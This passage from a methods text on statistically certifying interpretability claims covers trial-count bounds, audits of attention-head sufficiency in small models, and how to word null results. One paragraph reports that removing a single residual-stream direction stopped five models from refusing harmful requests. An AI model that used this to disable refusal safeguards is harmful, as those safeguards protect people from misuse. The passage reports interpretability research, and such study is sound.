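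Let $\theta$ be the network's actual mechanism and $\theta'$ any mechanism that would make the claim false. Experiment $a$ has outcome probabilities $P_\theta^a$ under the first and $P_{\theta'}^a$ under the second. If the experimenter spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on experiment $a$, the key quantity is

$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

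The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence, in nats, that one trial gives for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The infimum selects the false-claim mechanism hardest to distinguish from the real one, and the maximum selects the best way to divide the trials.

If $D^*$ is zero, the experimenter declares the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials there are. If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs an average of at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials, and one procedure approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ gets smaller. The theorem assumes finitely many possible experiments, each with finitely many outcomes. Every outcome must have a nonzero probability under every mechanism, and the probabilities must change continuously with the mechanism.

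Suppose the claim is that transplanting a certain set of heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.05$, supporting the claim requires at least 293 trials on average if the true rate is 94%, and at least about 5,230 if it is 91%. If the true rate is exactly 90%, no number of trials is enough.

How much testing a claim requires also depends on its logical form. An experimenter can show that some set of three heads is sufficient by finding one example, but must rule out every pair to show that no pair is sufficient. Many null results are claims of the second kind.

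He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were John-and-Mary sentences, recalling capitals and multiple-choice questions, in 16 combinations of model and task. After a preliminary search, they wrote down each claim about a sufficient set, the sets they would test and the expected number of trials before running the final tests on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most a given size was sufficient, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each. The other three claims may still be true, since failing to certify a claim doesn't refute it.

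Where their search found no sufficient single head, they also certified that no head worked at least 90% of the time. In the models with fewer heads, they did the same for pairs. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 56,280 pairs of heads, and ruling them all out on the multiple-choice task took only two interventions per pair, or 112,560 in total. Two failures were enough to reject a pair because one that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time.

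Testing many pairs doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the claim is false, at least one pair does reach 90%, and the experimenter can make the false claim only by wrongly rejecting that pair. But the number of interventions grows quickly with the number of heads tested together. At two interventions per combination, ruling out every pair in a model with 1,024 heads would take about a million interventions, and ruling out every triple would take about 357 million.

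In 6 of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of result together determined the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capitals, the smallest set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

These null results are about sufficiency, so they don't show that any head is unnecessary. The same method could certify a null result about necessity if the claim were that the behaviour survives at least 95% of the time whichever head the researcher removes. The guarantee would apply only to the kind of prompts, intervention and success criterion used in the test. The audits transplanted heads only at the last token and counted a success only when the preferred answer switched, so a pair that reliably moved the score most of the way to a switch would have failed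 every time.

One of the audits, by He and colleagues, did test removal. Earlier work had suggested that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Using 120 to 200 trials per model, they certified in five models that removing such a direction prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. Before removal, the models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, depending on the model; afterward, they refused at most 1.4%. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase. A garbled reply would therefore count as a success for the intervention, so the score alone doesn't show that the models had become willing to help.

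### Wording a null result

A useful report of a null names the routes, the combinations, the smallest effect the data exclude and the positive control. For an invented test of the French instruction in a 32-layer transformer, it might read:

We hid "Reply in French" from every later position, starting at prefill, at each of the 32 layers separately and at each of the 29 blocks of four neighbouring layers. The 400 prompts came from 40 templates, and we calculated confidence limits by template. For all 61 masks, the upper 95% limit on the loss was below 5% of the instruction's effect, so we can exclude a loss of 5% or more from any one of them on prompts like these. These results do not show that the model lacks a carrier. Hiding the instruction at all 32 layers removed the whole effect, so the model must be able to read it at several layers that do not all fit within one block of four. We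 did not test sets of non-neighbouring layers.

If some of the upper limits had been above 5%, those masks should have been reported as undecided. If hiding the instruction at all 32 layers had left part of its effect in place, that should have been reported as an instrument failure, and no conclusion should have been drawn from the other masks.
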